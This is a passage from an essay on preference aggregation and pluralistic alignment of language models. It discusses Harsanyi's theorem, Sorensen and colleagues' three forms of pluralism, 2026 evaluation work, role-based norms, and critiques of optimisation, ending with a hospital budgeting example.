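To see why, suppose the scores in the table of flats are the utilities of two people who will share a flat. Both would rather toss a coin between A and B, which is worth 0.5 to each, than take C for certain, which is worth 0.4. By unanimity, the group must prefer the toss to C. A gamble can't be better than both of its results, so the group must rank at least one of A and B above C.

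A pluralist can reply that once the coin has landed, one flatmate gets everything and the other gets nothing. A group may care how equal the results are, as well as how equal the chances were. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. He argued for equal weights, reasoning that a person who didn't know whose life she would lead should give each an equal chance. But the 0 and 1 on each person's utility scale are arbitrary, so equal weights mean little until somebody decides how to compare one flatmate's gain with the other's.

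Sorensen and colleagues suggest making concern for the worse-off adjustable. One formula they discuss for combining n people's utilities is:

welfare = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average, so A and B each score 0.5 and C scores 0.4. Raising α favours more equal results, and C ranks first once α passes about 0.24. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts. The formula makes a disagreement about fairness precise but doesn't resolve it, because people who disagree about C will also disagree about α.

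### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

When Sorensen and colleagues wrote in early 2024, developers mostly trained language models on an average of many people's preferences, which treats disagreement as noise. They proposed three other aims. A question that Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, shows how these differ:

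- *Overton pluralism:* the model presents all the reasonable answers, such as expanding the scheme, expanding it with exemptions, or leaving the streets alone. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism:* if a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers faithfully from that viewpoint.
- *Distributional pluralism:* if 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three views, the model gives each answer that often.

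Each aim requires someone to make a choice. An Overton model needs a rule for which answers count as reasonable, and a bad rule makes weak views appear as credible as strong ones. A steerable model can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats a harmful opinion in proportion to how many people in the population hold it, and a general chatbot has no obvious population to match. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all three aims, and that some uses, such as customer support, need consistent answers.

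They also compared models from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families before and after alignment training, using international opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire. In nearly every case, the distribution of the model's answers was closer to people's before alignment training. On the survey questions for the United States, the distance between Gemma's answers and Americans' rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after alignment training, where 0 is a perfect match. A likely reason is that a model trained to predict text learns how often people write different things, whereas preference training doesn't reward it for keeping those proportions. These models are all old now, so the results show only what early alignment training did.

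### Tests in 2026

Researchers have since built tests for each aim. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two for Overton pluralism. OvertonBench measures how many human viewpoints a model represents, and PluralEval groups the opinions in real online discussions and checks which of these groups a model's answer expresses. Others have tried to train models for breadth directly. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single small model instead of merging the answers of several.

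The range of views a language model appears to cover depends on what the tester counts. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), models wrote book reviews while playing different characters. Google's Gemini 2.5 touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. But all the models covered considerably fewer of the human perspectives, which are combinations of points, such as admiring the prose while finding the plot dull.

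Wu and Bodhwani, who surveyed 70 works, explain how a model can pass a test without representing people well. An Overton model can cover more views by generating some that nobody holds, so testers also have to measure how many of its views people hold. When told to speak for a group, a steerable model may change its answer without moving closer to what that group thinks. A distributional model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting every group in it. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, a model that swaps the two figures still predicts the correct total of 50%.

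Only 29 of the 70 works specified both a pluralist aim and the actual people whose views would decide success. None of those on Overton pluralism examined separate countries or subgroups. Matching people's answers may not be enough either, because answers alone do not always show which values a model is applying. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one kind of organisational decision, models reached similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

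### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating combined preferences as the target at all. In one example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the replies shows how many users would enjoy the stories, but not whether the model should write them. The developer could instead give copyright holders a veto.

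Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A driverless car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should serve its user without harming others, and when the user faces options that are hard to compare, it should help her understand them instead of pretending to know which is best. They argue that existing training already works partly in this way. The people who rate answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than what they want for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard for assistants.

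Negotiators would have to settle a limited set of rules, which is easier than ranking every possible outcome. People could pursue different ends within those rules. The proposal also doesn't rely on a developer being impartially benevolent towards all of humanity, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider politically unrealistic.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to negotiation because negotiation need not produce a complete ranking, but this means it may produce no answer when people disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use norms that people would agree to if they bargained, and that each group could run its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. Where a system seriously harms third parties, they argue, people have a strong incentive to agree at least on minimal safety standards.

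The appeal to hypothetical agreement is the least convincing of these replies, because somebody has to predict what people would accept, and that prediction is a proxy nobody has approved. Real bargains favour whoever can most easily walk away, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want fair starting conditions, which they say will take political reform as well as technical work. Norms also don't replace optimisation entirely, because an assistant that obeys them still has to choose among the permitted answers and may do so by maximising a score.

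### Letting context decide

The proposal that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026 follows a similar pattern, but the system itself has to identify the objectives and constraints that matter in the situation. It then discards any action that breaks a constraint and picks the remaining action that best satisfies softer preferences, such as fluency. Asking a question, refusing and referring the matter to a person all count as actions.

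For example, summarising a document may be harmless when it belongs to the user but wrong when it contains someone else's private data. Zhou and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can fail here. If answering and refusing each receive the same scores for both documents, the sum ranks the two responses the same way each time, so it must be wrong for one of the documents. They acknowledge that the sum can work if its inputs include whose data the document contains. The proof is therefore a reason to describe the situation better, not to give up having an objective, much as the robot with the coloured buttons needed a memory.

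Zhou and colleagues' test for when a single score is good enough is more useful. The score should rank actions roughly as the relevant people would, the action it ranks highest should rarely break a constraint, and both should hold under unusual or hostile conditions. Developers could check all of this. But Zhou and colleagues offer no complete algorithm and no experiments, and they warn that the component that identifies the context could itself become an unreliable proxy.

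Someone also has to write the procedure that settles conflicts between objectives, and Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this brings back the original difficulty. A Pareto front can represent conflicting values without ranking them, but a system that acts has to pick one option from it. The system can use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which is impractical if it makes many decisions. Adding preferences about how to resolve conflicts doesn't help, because people disagree about those too.

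Spizzirri is right that no formal method removes the need to decide, but his three ways of deciding are better than he suggests. No weighted sum would select flat C, so the tenant who picks it from the front isn't using hidden weights. A formula such as multiplying the scores would fit her choice, but choosing once doesn't commit her to using that formula again. Picking arbitrarily among options that everyone accepts does little harm, and groups often settle disputes by votes or lots without claiming to have found the correct weights. Asking a person to decide is impractical for millions of conversations but normal for a city's annual budget.

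He thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise. His main objection is to using them for autonomous systems, which he considers dangerous when the system changes the world its specification was written for. In his view, regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. He would prefer systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, but says it is an open question whether anyone can build them.

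### Whether values should be targets

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) draws on anthropology to question whether optimisation should be the aim. She grants that it is powerful in logistics, route planning and resource allocation, where it is clear what counts as better, but she objects to extending it to relationships, care and human flourishing.

One of her examples is German scientific forestry, which from the 18th century replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced timber trees. Timber production rose, but the loss of undergrowth and wildlife eventually degraded the soil, and the forests became more vulnerable to storms and disease. This is good evidence that leaving things out of an objective can do harm, but a forester could respond by adding soil and wildlife to the objective.

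She also argues that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas the right amount of courage, for instance, depends on the danger. This criticism is fair for many objectives but not for optimisation itself, because an objective can be highest at a moderate value, as was the reward for the language models that had to hold a quantity at a target.

Her example of friendship is harder to answer. A friendship that someone pursues for its social usefulness is no longer a friendship, she writes, so a better measure of friendship wouldn't help the person maximising it. But others can still optimise the conditions for friendship. A town can choose bus times that make it easier for friends to meet, without anyone treating a friend as a means to a score. Schmer-Galunder also worries that a society which fixes one definition of flourishing and optimises for it stops asking what flourishing is.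 Pluralist procedures reduce that risk only if people can reopen the resulting decisions.

### Two hospital programmes

Defenders of a single objective reply that every choice gives up one thing for another, even if nobody states the rate of exchange. They add that people who refuse to set a rate may trade at inconsistent rates and waste resources.

A hospital board might fund two programmes. Heart screening in a remote district saves one more life for every extra €200,000, and infection control in the city saves one for every extra €50,000. If the board moves €1 million from screening to infection control, and the costs per life stay the same, five more people die in the district and 20 fewer die in the city. If the board leaves that money in screening because it refuses to put a price on life, 15 more people die overall. A board that maximised lives saved within its budget would keep moving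 money until an extra euro saved as many lives in one programme as in the other.

A pluralist can answer that the move isn't a Pareto improvement if the board counts the two places separately, because the district loses. The board may owe more to people who have few other services, or it may have promised them screening. But these grounds justify keeping the current budget only if saving one person in the district matters at least as much as saving four in the city. Board members can use this ratio even if they would never maximise a weighted sum. A member who gives the district no priority and one who counts its lives double should both support the move. Only members who count its lives at least four times as much, or who think the promise is binding however many lives the move would save, have reason to object, and the board can hear their case before it votes.

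The same board might also run a second hospital where the costs are reversed, at €50,000 per life saved in its remote district and €200,000 in its city. Moving €1 million to the cheaper programme in each hospital would then save 15 more people in the remote districts and 15 more in the cities. No priority for either group can justify the old budgets, so in this case they are wasteful whatever rate of exchange one accepts between the groups. But the board can discover the waste only if both hospitals measure what it costs them to save a life, which gives pluralists a reason to collect the figures even if they refuse to maximise the total number of lives saved.
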